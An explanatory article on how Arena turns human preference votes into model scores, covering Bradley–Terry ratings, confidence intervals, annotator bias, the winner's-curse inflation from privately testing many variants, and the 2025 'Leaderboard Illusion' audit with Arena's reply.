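# Human preference votes in AI evaluation: repeated testing, annotator bias and the controls for both

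## How do human votes become a model's score?

In human preference evaluation, people read two AI models' answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical procedure then turns many votes into one score per model. The best-known example is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November drew on 9,241,799 votes about 427 models. These scores can mislead because a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, and because the voters, called annotators, may favour answers that are longer, better formatted or more confident but no more correct.

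A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a condolence letter, has no single correct answer. Evaluators therefore ask people to judge the responses. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also criticises fixed tests because their questions stay the same for years and can leak into the text on which later models train. Developers can use another AI model as the judge, which is cheap, but Arena (2026) reported in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

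Voters are asked to pick the better of two answers, not to mark each out of ten, because people mark differently and one may give a seven where another would give a nine. Chiang and colleagues thought it hard to hold a crowd of strangers to a common marking scheme, which a comparison doesn't need.

### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A visitor types a prompt on any subject. The site draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. If neither is clearly ahead, the visitor can keep chatting with both. The visitor then votes using one of the four buttons listed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026): A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site draws a new pair for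 the next prompt.

Visitors can also choose models by name and compare them, but those votes don't count toward the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site also converts 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and votes from these battles have counted since May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

Arena began in 2023 as a Berkeley-led project of LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes as a collaboration among five universities. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced it that May in *Chatbot Arena*, with a leaderboard based on about a week of votes. The founders incorporated it as a company in April 2025 and it started selling evaluations that September, The Next Web (2026) reports. In January 2026 LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, claimed more than 5 million monthly users and named OpenAI,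 Google and xAI among the firms it works with. Annualised revenue reached $100 million in June. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports a further investment in October. Arena therefore both ranks AI labs' models and sells services to AI labs. That doesn't make the rankings wrong, but it is a good reason to want the calculations to be public. Much of the calculation is public, because LMArena has published the code behind the scores as *Arena-Rank*.

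### From wins to strengths

The share of battles a model wins is a reliable score only when all models face the same opponents. If a middling model faces mostly weak opponents and wins 76% of its battles, while an excellent model faces only its closest rivals and wins 50%, the middling model ranks higher. Arena has this problem because Chiang and colleagues deliberately paired models of similar strength more often, as the order of those pairs was least certain, and close pairings pull every win rate towards 50%.

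The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, corrects for the opposition. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths. Writing ξ for strength:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B)))

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning a vote. As one becomes stronger relative to the other, its chance of winning approaches 1 but never reaches it. Logistic regression then estimates the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong opponent raises a model's estimated strength more than beating a weak one, because a win over a weak opponent was already likely. The method can count a tie as half a win and half a loss.

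Raw strengths come out as small decimals, and Arena stretches them onto a scale that chess players will recognise. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and call it purely cosmetic. (The 400 belongs to strengths written as powers of ten. For the formula above, the multiplier is 400/ln 10, or about 174.) The result is the Arena score. If d is one model's lead in points, its chance of winning is:

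P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 10-point lead means a win rate of 51.4%. A 50-point lead means 57.1%, and a 100-point lead means 64.0%. On the 22 November leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, a 7-point lead that means a win rate of 51%.

In its first months the site used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Elo gives recent games more weight, and its results depend on the order of the games. That suits people, whose form changes, but is of little use when the competitor is a fixed piece of software. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, and reported significantly more stable ratings.

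### How precise is a score?

A score built on votes contains luck, and for a simple case the amount is easy to work out. Take a model that fights n battles against opponents of known strength, all exactly as strong as itself. Each battle is then a fair coin toss. The share of heads in n tosses typically misses one half by 0.5/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 tosses. To convert that into Arena points, divide by the slope of the win-rate curve. At equal strength the slope is (ln 10/400) × ½ × ½, or 0.00144 per point, so one Arena point is worth about a seventh of a percentage point. That gives:

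standard error ≈ (0.5/√n) / 0.00144 ≈ 347/√n points

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score. For evenly matched models, it is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is about 11 points at 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets for listing a model, and 6.3 points at 3,000. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many votes. Lopsided battles are less informative, so for a model that wins 76% of the time, the 347 rises to about 407.

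Arena publishes 95% confidence intervals. A procedure of this kind should capture the true score 95 times in 100, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. At 1,000 votes that means plus or minus 22 points, which is a lot on a crowded board. On the leaderboard that Arena showed on 18 November 2026, 22 points separated 10th place from 40th. The same board allows a check of the rule of thumb:

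| Votes for the model | Margin by the rule | Margin on Arena's board |
|---|---|---|
| 4,273 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| 20,779 | ±4.7 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | ±2.3 | ±3 |
| 194,909 | ±1.5 | ±3 |

The rule works well for newer models but predicts margins that are too narrow for the most heavily tested ones. This is most likely because the opponents' strengths are themselves estimates and older models have been in many uneven battles. Arena's reweighting, which gives over-represented battles less influence, may also widen the margins.

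Two models whose intervals overlap might belong in the opposite order, so since November 2025 Arena has shown both a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is the model's position by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. LMArena defines a model's best rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst rank also counts the other models whose intervals overlap its own.

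On the 18 November leaderboard, a Google model ranked first with a score of 1,526 ± 10 and a rank spread of 1 to 3. A Meta model in third place scored 1,511 ± 6. The upper end of its range, 1,517, was just above the lower end of the leader's, 1,516, so it might be the best model on the list despite trailing by 15 points, and its rank spread was 1 to 8. The Anthropic model in fourth place had an upper end of 1,513, below the lower ends of both Google models above it, so its rank spread started at 3.

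Before the change, Arena displayed only each model's best possible rank, which favored models with few votes. On the November board, a Moonshot model was in 24th place with 3,995 votes and a possible range of 9th to 50th. A Google model was in 21st place with 132,181 votes and a possible range of 13th to 31st. The old rule would have placed the Moonshot model 9th and the Google model 13th, only because the Moonshot model's rank was less certain.

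A 95% interval applies to one model at a time, so on a board of 427 models, about 21 intervals should miss the true score even if all were calculated correctly. Chiang and colleagues also calculated wider intervals meant to hold for all models at once.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The votes have to be representative of the use that the score is supposed to describe, because the score is an average over whatever visitors happen to ask. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had an AI judge compare OpenAI's GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations, which correspond to leads of nearly 600 and about 23 Arena points. Figures based on 30 prompts are rough, but the difference between the topics is too large to be explained by the small sample.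 Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

Bradley–Terry also assumes one consistent order of strength. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and is expected to win 76% of their battles. Bradley–Terry can't represent a loop like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When real votes contain such loops, the regression returns the scores that fit them best overall. Chiang and colleagues use robust "sandwich" standard errors, which keep the intervals valid for those best-fit scores, but a single ranking still can't describe a loop correctly.

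Finally, the comparisons must form a connected network. If a group of models had only been compared with one another, adding 200 points to every score in the group would leave their predicted win rates unchanged, so no number of votes within the group could place it relative to other models. LLaMA 13B, a 2023 model that is second from the bottom of the current board, has almost certainly never been compared directly with Gemini 4 Carbon. The gap between their scores is estimated through a long chain of shared opponents, and errors can build up along the chain.

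### Random error and bias

Confidence intervals cover random error from the chance selection of prompts and voters, but not bias, which consistently shifts votes in one direction and doesn't shrink as more votes are collected. Suppose voters' preference for long answers raises a model's score by 15 points. At 1,000 votes, the interval of ±22 points will still include the model's unbiased score about seven times in ten. At 100,000 votes, the interval shrinks to about ±2 points around a score that is still about 15 points too high, which makes the wrong score look reliable.

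In the battles it creates from ordinary chats, Arena found that the answer on the left had an advantage, as did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Collecting more votes would have measured these biases more precisely without removing them. Arena instead added a term for each to the regression, which separates the effects of position and company from the model's strength. Style control, Arena's adjustment for length and formatting, works the same way.

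Careless votes that amount to coin flips pull a model's win rate towards one half, and collecting more votes does not average this out. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students act as experts and judge 160 battles again, blind, checking facts with a search engine. The experts agreed with the crowd in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to crowd voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B 81% of the time by the crowd's votes, and 89% and 87% of the time by the two experts' votes. That is a lead of about 250 Arena points by the crowd's votes and 330 to 370 by the experts'. The sample is small, though a second pairing, with GPT-3.5-Turbo, leaned the same way.

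Random error can turn into bias. One test of one model is about as likely to give a score that is too high as one that is too low. But if a developer tests ten versions and publishes only the highest score, that score tends to be too high, because picking the highest favours versions that got lucky.

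## How much does picking the best of many tests raise a score?

Suppose a developer enters the same model on Arena twice, under two labels, and publishes only the higher score. Each score is correct on average, with a standard error of 11 points, the usual figure at 1,000 votes. The higher score equals the mean of the two plus half the gap between them. That mean is also correct on average, so the published score is too high by half the average gap. For normally distributed errors, the average gap is 1.13 standard errors, so publishing the higher score adds 0.56 standard errors, or about 6 points, on average.

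The best of many test scores tends to be too high, an error statisticians call selection bias or the winner's curse. The error grows with the number of tests, because the highest of N scores stays below a given mark only if all N scores do. A single score has an 84% chance of falling below the mark one standard error above the true score. The chance that ten scores all fall below it is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%, so the best of ten is at least one standard error too high about four times in five. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses this argument to prove that choosing the maximum always raises the expected score, provided the scores vary.

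For N identical variants with independent, normally distributed errors:

expected excess = k(N) × standard error

Here k(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has no simple general formula, but the University of Washington has a table of values up to N = 39, and an approximation in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.25 for N = 50.

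| Identical variants tested | k(N) | Excess at 1,000 votes each | Excess at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tests. At 1,000 votes, going from one test to ten adds 17 points, and the next forty tests add only 8.

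*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were identical and had 1,000 votes each, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average (2.00 standard errors of 11 points each). The winner's 95% confidence interval would also contain its true strength only about half the time. Each score has a 2.5% chance of being so high that its interval misses the true strength, so the chance that none of the 27 is that high is 0.975^27, or about 0.50.

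*The Leaderboard Illusion* replaces k(N) with √(2 ln N), a loose upper bound. At N = 27 it gives 2.57, while the correct value is 2.00. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the paper's formula gives a gain of 17.7 points, the exact k gives about 14, and a simulation in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gave around 11.

### When the variants really differ

Developers have little reason to test exact copies. Their variants differ in training data or settings, and some are better than others. Let t be the spread (standard deviation) of the variants' true strengths and e the spread of the errors, which is the standard error of each score. Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured scores have a spread of √(t² + e²), and the winner's expected lead over the average variant is:

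measured lead = k(N) × √(t² + e²)

A variant can come first because it is strong or because its votes were lucky. If strengths and errors are both normally distributed, the lead splits in proportion to the variances:

real share = t² / (t² + e²)

luck share = e² / (t² + e²)

Hu and Tang (2026) derive this split in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* and point out that it is the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will show up in their offspring.

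With 27 variants and t = e = 11, the measured scores have a spread of 15.6 points, so the winner leads the average variant by about 31. Half of that lead, 15.5 points, is real, and the other half is luck. Among identical variants, luck would add 22 points. It adds less here because a variant can also win by being better. Real differences therefore make the winner's lead larger and its score less misleading. Raising the votes to 4,000 per variant reduces e to 5.5 and the lead to about 25 points, of which 20 are real and 5 are luck.

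The size of the bias depends on how much of the lead counts as bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts all of it, and gives about 56 points for 50 variants with a true spread of 20 and 3,000 votes each. With the exact k, the lead is 47 points, and only about 4 of them are luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, objects that this confuses random error with the choice of a better model, and argues that a benchmark is partly meant to help choose the best model. The arithmetic supports Arena here, since most of the lead comes from choosing a better model, but it doesn't show whether "better" means anything more than "more popular on Arena".

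A developer uses a leaderboard test to choose the best variant, while a reader wants an accurate estimate of the released variant's strength. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that are often confused. Suppose the winning variant scores 1,430 but has a true strength of 1,410, and a variant that did worse in the test has the highest true strength, 1,415. The winning score is 20 points above the winner's true strength and 15 above the best variant's. The 5-point difference is the regret, which is what the developer loses by releasing the wrong variant. In the paper's simulations, choosing the variant with the highest measured score worked best for keeping regret low, so it is sensible for a developer to release the top scorer. But if the developer also publishes that score as an estimate of the variant's strength, the estimate will tend to be too high.

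### What fresh votes remove

The winner's luck sits entirely in the votes that selected it. People who vote later know nothing about the contest between variants, and their errors are as likely to push the score down as up. If Arena pools n testing votes with m fresh ones, the score is roughly a weighted average of the two, and the excess shrinks accordingly:

remaining excess ≈ original excess × n / (n + m)

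The 22-point excess from picking the best of 27 identical variants falls to 11 points after 1,000 fresh votes, 5.5 after 3,000 and 2.2 after 9,000. By then the model has 10,000 votes in total, and the remaining excess is smaller than its standard error of 3.5 points. LMArena is right that the excess fades quickly for a model that stays in battles, but a score published on the day of release, before any fresh votes, includes all 22 points.

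Counting only fresh votes removes the excess immediately but makes the score less precise. For a model with 1,000 testing votes and 2,000 fresh ones, the standard error is 6.3 points if Arena pools them and 7.8 if it discards the testing votes. Pooling leaves an excess of about 7 points, so discarding the testing votes seems better.

The same principle works for tests with an answer key. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use one part of a question pool to compare the candidates and another to score the chosen one, then repeat this over many splits. They do this to estimate how well the whole procedure of searching and choosing will do on new questions, rather than how well the winner did on the questions used to choose it.

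The real part of the winner's lead remains in fresh votes. In the example with t = e = 11, the lead settles at about 15.5 points, however many people vote.

### Where the formulas break down

**Shared errors.** An error common to all variants moves their scores together, so it doesn't affect which one wins. If the variants' errors have correlation ρ, the excess for identical variants is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.5 the 22-point excess falls to about 15.5 points. Hu and Tang tested candidates against the same predecessor on the same questions and found that 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to each candidate. Arena's private variants get their own prompts and voters, so their errors should be closer to independent, though they share errors in the estimated strengths of their opponents.

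The formulas assume that every variant has the same number of votes. A variant with 250 votes has twice the standard error of one with 1,000, so it is more likely to take first place by luck. The dilution formula also assumes that a fresh vote is as informative as a testing vote. That assumption fails if the model later faces much weaker or stronger opponents.

**Repeated looks.** A developer who watches a score and stops when it is high is also picking the best of several results, even with only one model. Suppose the developer checks after 1,000 votes, publishes if the score is above the model's true strength, and otherwise waits for another 1,000 votes and publishes the score from all 2,000. The published score will be 2.2 points too high on average, and more frequent checks would increase the error.

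A developer that publishes only its successes can mislead readers even if it tests each version once. A new version that is truly 11 points weaker than its well-measured predecessor will beat the predecessor's score about one time in six in a test with a standard error of 11 points. Hu and Tang calculate that the average error in those wins is 1.53 standard errors, or 17 points here, so the new version looks about 6 points better than the old one when it is actually 11 points worse.

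With a thousand votes, the errors in the scores are close to normally distributed, but the candidates' true strengths may not be. Some candidates in Hu and Tang's experiments were extremely bad, and the formula that assumes normal distributions then overestimated how much of the winner's lead was real.

### Variants that suit the crowd

So far, a "real" lead has meant one that a new set of Arena voters would confirm. A variant can win votes because its answers are more correct or useful, or because voters like the way it writes, such as at greater length. New voters from the same population have the same tastes and will favor the same variant again, so repeating the vote doesn't show which reason explains the lead.

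The formula can be extended to separate quality from appeal to taste if the two vary independently. The true variance is then t² = q² + b², where q is the spread in quality and b the spread in appeal to taste, and the winner's lead divides in the proportions q² : b² : e². If quality and taste each account for half of t² in the example with 27 variants, just under 8 points of the 31-point lead reflect quality, just under 8 reflect taste and 15.5 are luck. Collecting plenty of fresh votes will remove the luck and leave a lead of 15.5 points, half of which reflects taste. If variants that please voters tend to be less accurate, quality makes up a smaller share of the lead, and the winner can even be less accurate than the average variant.

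A second sample can fail badly as a safeguard, as research on other kinds of decisions shows. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting designed so that no method could beat random assignment. A standard evaluation, which used a statistical model to predict who would find work, still showed employment gains of around 60%. Using separate data to choose and evaluate the assignments doesn't solve the problem if the models fitted to the two datasets have similar systematic errors. The parallel with Arena is loose because its votes are actual choices, so they measure visitors' preferences directly. They become biased only when someone treats them as a measure of something else, such as accuracy.

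The Decoder quotes Arena's team as saying that if private testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people, that is "a positive thing". This is reasonable for a company that wants to know which chatbot Arena's visitors will enjoy, but much less reassuring for a hospital that needs one to get drug doses right.

There is some evidence, from training rather than selection, that developers can gain on Arena-style prompts without gaining much elsewhere. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* raised the share of Arena data in its fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that the result can't be converted into Arena points because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the effect, but a weaker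 reason to doubt its direction.

### When each test guides the next version

The calculations above cover one-off selection, in which a developer builds all the variants, tests them and picks one. In adaptive testing, the developer studies each result before building the next version, which changes how much of the score gain comes from luck and how much from fit.

Suppose a developer can run 25 tests, again with t = e = 11. Testing 25 variants at once gives the winner a real lead of about 15 points, plus 15 points of luck. Suppose the developer instead runs five rounds of five variants, building each new set around the previous winner. Each round adds about 9 real points, for a total of 45. The final score contains only about 9 points of luck, because each round uses new votes and luck from earlier rounds doesn't carry over. Adaptive testing therefore leaves less luck in the published score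 and makes the model far better suited to the voters. If half of the true variance is a matter of taste, about 23 of the 45 real points reflect taste.

That example is too generous because it assumes that new variants are on average as good as the winner they start from. Hu and Tang studied AI models trying to improve their own instructions. In their main experiments, a Qwen model (from Alibaba) received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new instructions. The program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on a small set of test questions, and repeated the process for up to 20 rounds with the same questions. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying messages from bank customers and solving school mathematics problems. No humans voted, and scores are percentages of correct answers, so a "point" here is a percentage point, not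 an Arena point.

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they were meant to replace. With 16 test questions, the winning rewrite's real lead over the average rewrite in its round was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. For comparison, that share is 50% when t = e.

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance. They scored the final instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. After selection on 16 questions, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on those 600. After selection on 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the banking task with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points, but accuracy on the 600 questions did not detectably change (it ended 0.6 points lower). Selecting on more questions also led to better instructions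 on the question-classification task, but not in mathematics.

The formula for one-off selection was accurate on average in the first round. With 16 questions, the measured gains of accepted rewrites were 9.1 points too high on average, and the formula predicted 9.0, although it missed by several points on individual tasks. In later rounds, when rewrites replaced an already selected instruction, their gains were overstated by 5.2 points, while the formula predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest an explanation they call lock-in, in which luck had already inflated the current instruction's score on those 16 questions, so a rewrite had to beat that inflated score to replace it. Luck still accumulated over the first few rounds, but more slowly than if each round had added the full predicted amount. Lock-in may also keep a lucky instruction in place over better ones.

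Hu and Tang also found the problem beyond simple loops, in GEPA, a published program for improving instructions. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's own scores rose by 18.8 points on the banking task, but the real improvement was 1.2 points.

Hu and Tang removed the bias, on average, by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions never used for selection. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. The typical error in the estimated gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still about as large as a typical gain, so detecting small improvements would take a few hundred questions.

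Unlike these loops, Arena's private tests collect new votes for each variant, so luck is less likely to build up from round to round. The protection is partial because many of the prompts visitors type are repeats or near-repeats of prompts from other months, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Even if every prompt is new, variants can still fit the crowd's tastes more closely with each round. Holding back some of Arena's votes for a final check wouldn't reveal this, since those votes would come from the same crowd.

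## What did the 2025 audit of Arena find, and what did Arena reply?

In late April 2025, thirteen researchers published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and concluded that private testing gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. LMArena soon published a reply, welcoming some of the recommendations and disputing many of the numbers.

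Both sides had something at stake. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that enters its own models on Arena. BetaKit reported at the time that Cohere's Command A ranked 19th. The authors disclose that the study began with a complaint. Cohere staff noticed that one of their models was appearing in fewer battles than its rivals and wrote to Arena in November 2024. During the discussion that followed, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at once. Arena relies on developers to supply models and now sells evaluations to them. Readers can check much of the dispute with arithmetic.

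### Counting the hidden models

Arena leaves battles with private variants out of the data it releases, so the researchers looked for them on the site. From January to March 2025 they ran a script that started roughly 150 battles a day, 5,864 in total. The script asked both models who they were, recorded the replies and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes shouldn't have affected the rankings. The researchers also collected about 500 battles from Arena's separate vision leaderboard, where models answer questions about images.

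| Developer | Private variants, main leaderboard | Additional variants, vision leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each | 0 |

Meta privately tested a total of 43 variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 family of models in April. The study also included variants from Cohere, which had never tested privately before.

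These counts may be too low. The audit did not identify who made another 14 anonymous models, and its sample of 150 battles a day could easily miss a variant that was on the site for only a few days.

Some of the attributions may also be wrong, because a model's description of itself is weak evidence of who built it. Several entries that called themselves ChatGPT were Arena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another model. Nvidia's two entries described themselves as built on Meta's Llama, which other companies can download and modify. A private model that replied "Llama, trained by Meta" could therefore have come from another company. The evidence is weakest for seven of Meta's 27 variants, all labelled "unicorn-engine", which gave only 18 identifying replies between them. However, LMArena knew who had submitted each model, and it disputed many figures in its published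 reply but not the 27, which is probably the best reason to believe that number.

The researchers could count private variants but could not see their scores, so they couldn't show that Meta released the top scorer or measure how much Meta gained from having 27 variants to choose from. Some of the 27 may have been models of different sizes, or successive stages of one model, rather than candidates for a single release.

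Some circumstantial evidence also predates the scraping. A Gemini model from Google took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and a second Gemini model regained the lead a day later. The researchers thought it unlikely that one company could top the board twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel. Google could instead have entered regular snapshots of one model during training, but that too would have given it several chances at first place.

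### Was private testing public and open to everyone?

The researchers called the testing of many variants an "unstated policy". LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. In a post on that date, LMSYS (2024) did say that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. The post describes how Arena tests a single model, adding it under an anonymous label and collecting votes until its rating is stable.

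Those steps don't settle whether a developer may test 27 variants and release one, and LMArena's own reply weakens its case on this point. The company promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version didn't make this clear. The statement now appears in a later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Under that version, a developer receives its model's score and up to 20% of the votes, and can withdraw the model before the rating is stable, so it can abandon a test that is going badly.

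It is harder to settle whether every developer had the same access to private testing. Sara Hooker, the head of Cohere Labs and the audit's senior author, told reporters that "only a handful" of companies knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Study Accuses LM Arena of Helping Top AI Labs Game Its Benchmark*. LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked if there was capacity, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

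The nine tests show that Arena agreed when a developer asked, but other developers may not have known they could ask. Cohere found out only after complaining about something else. The researchers found no private models from academic labs, but they found one each from Reka and StepFun, which are much smaller than Google or Meta, so private testing was not limited to the largest companies. Most likely, Arena allowed private testing for whoever asked and did little to tell everyone else about it, which would still have favoured companies in regular contact with its staff.

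Arena first responded publicly in a post on X, where it made a different defence: the policy stopped developers from "just reporting the highest score", because Arena publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found this disappointing because it avoided the main criticism. If a developer tests 20 variants and releases the one that scored highest, the released model's score is the highest score. Willison wanted a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

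### A hundred points or eleven?

In a simulation, the audit's researchers drew the strengths of several variants at random from a normal distribution centred on 1,200 points and kept the highest. They did this 100 times for each number of variants from 1 to 50 and averaged the results. In the main text, they put the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points.

An appendix to the same paper, in the revised version of May 2025, gives a gain of 50 points for 20 variants and cites the same plot. The two figures can't both be right, since 20 variants should produce a larger gain than ten. The multiplier k(N) is 1.54 for ten variants, so a 100-point gain requires a spread of about 65 points between them. For 20 variants it is 1.87, so a 50-point gain requires a spread of about 27 points. Perhaps the researchers redrew the plot with a smaller spread and forgot to update one of the passages.

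LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. This is correct, and doubling the assumed spread would double the gain. The 100-point figure therefore doesn't measure anything that happened on Arena. LMArena's own estimate, for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, was about 11 points.

The figures of 100 and 11 measure different things. The researchers' 100 comes from a simulation that draws the variants' true strengths, with no votes and no random error, so none of that gain is luck. LMArena's 11 covers only the gain from luck.

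LMArena's figure of 11 points for the excess due to luck is slightly low, since the exact formula gives about 14 for 50 clones (identical copies under different names). Ties may account for some of the difference, because they make results less variable than coin tosses. If a third of all votes were ties, the standard error would fall from 6.3 points to 5.2 and the expected excess to just under 12.

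The assumption of 3,000 votes is more doubtful. LMArena said in the same reply that it had been announcing the scores of privately tested models once they reached 2,000 votes, counted from the beginning of testing. The first published score could therefore rest largely or entirely on the votes that had picked the winner. With 2,000 votes for each of 27 clones, the best score would be about 16 points too high on average. The gain from real differences between variants doesn't fade with new votes, and it raises a question of fairness, because unequal access to testing can reverse the order of two companies even if every score is accurate. The researchers illustrated this with a second simulation. Suppose that company A's variants average 1,200 points and company B's average 1,220, with a spread of 27 points in each family. Company A tests ten variants on Arena and releases the best, at about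 1,241. Company B doesn't know that it can do this, so it picks a variant without Arena's help and scores 1,220 on average. The leaderboard correctly ranks A's released model higher, since voters do prefer it. But a reader who concludes that A builds better models would be wrong, because B's variants are better on average. B has probably left a better variant unreleased, and with ten tests of its own it would have reached about 1,261.

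### Two tests on the real site

The researchers also tried the strategy on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two clones of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that handles text and images, without telling Arena they were identical. One clone scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied with the confidence intervals, which it had earlier shared with the researchers. One clone scored 1,069 ± 27, and the other scored 1,054, with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. The audit gave the second score as 1,052, but the 2-point difference doesn't affect the argument. Dividing the margins by 1.96 gives standard errors of about 14 and 10 points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 17 points. Two clones with these standard errors would score 14 points apart on average, and they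 would be at least 17 points apart about one time in three.

The gap was therefore ordinary noise, as LMArena said, and the test revealed no fault in Arena's measurements. The researchers' point about rank also holds, because random error put one copy of the model five places above the other, and a developer free to publish either copy would publish the higher one. If the errors were smaller, the developer would gain less by entering the model twice.

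LMArena also argued that because the intervals overlapped, there was no evidence that the rankings would differ. This would have been a good answer if Arena had displayed tied ranks for all models with overlapping intervals, but at the time it displayed each model's best possible rank, which depended on the upper end of its interval. The upper ends were 1,096 for one clone and between 1,072 and 1,076 for the other, at least 20 points apart and further apart than the scores. The luckier clone also had the wider interval, which helped it under that rule.

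The researchers describe the clone test as a lower bound on the benefit of multiple entries. One pair of clones can't establish a lower bound, because the same test could have produced a gap of 2 points or 40. The researchers stopped at two clones to avoid taking more of the volunteers' time, so the test is only an illustration. The formula for the expected higher of two scores gives a better estimate. With these standard errors, publishing the higher score adds about 7 points on average.

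For the second test, the researchers entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists in Cohere's internal evaluations, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If these scores were about as precise as those of the clones, two equally strong models would score 38 points apart less than 3% of the time. Voters probably preferred the higher-scoring variant, although the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 38 points.

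This test is closer to what developers do. Choosing between the finalists at random would have given Cohere an average score of 1,078, while choosing by Arena score gave it 1,097. Part of that 19-point gain is luck and would fade with new votes. The finalists' scores also give a rough idea of how far apart real variants are, which was an assumption in the simulation. A spread of 27 points would put two variants about 30 points apart on average, and a spread of 65 would put them about 73 apart. The finalists were 38 points apart, which is closer to what a spread of 27 would produce, but a single pair can't rule out a spread of 65.

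Both tests also show that a small gain in score could move a model up several places. Four models fell within a 17-point gap and nine within a 38-point gap, or about one place for every 4 points. LMArena called the effect of private testing "minimal". An 11-point lead is a minimal difference in quality, since it means winning 51.6% of battles, but with models this closely spaced it was also worth about three places.

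### Does training on Arena's prompts help?

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends it, and testing more variants brings in more prompts. The researchers report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. They also found that Arena entered some companies' models in far more battles than others, which widened the gap in how much data companies received.

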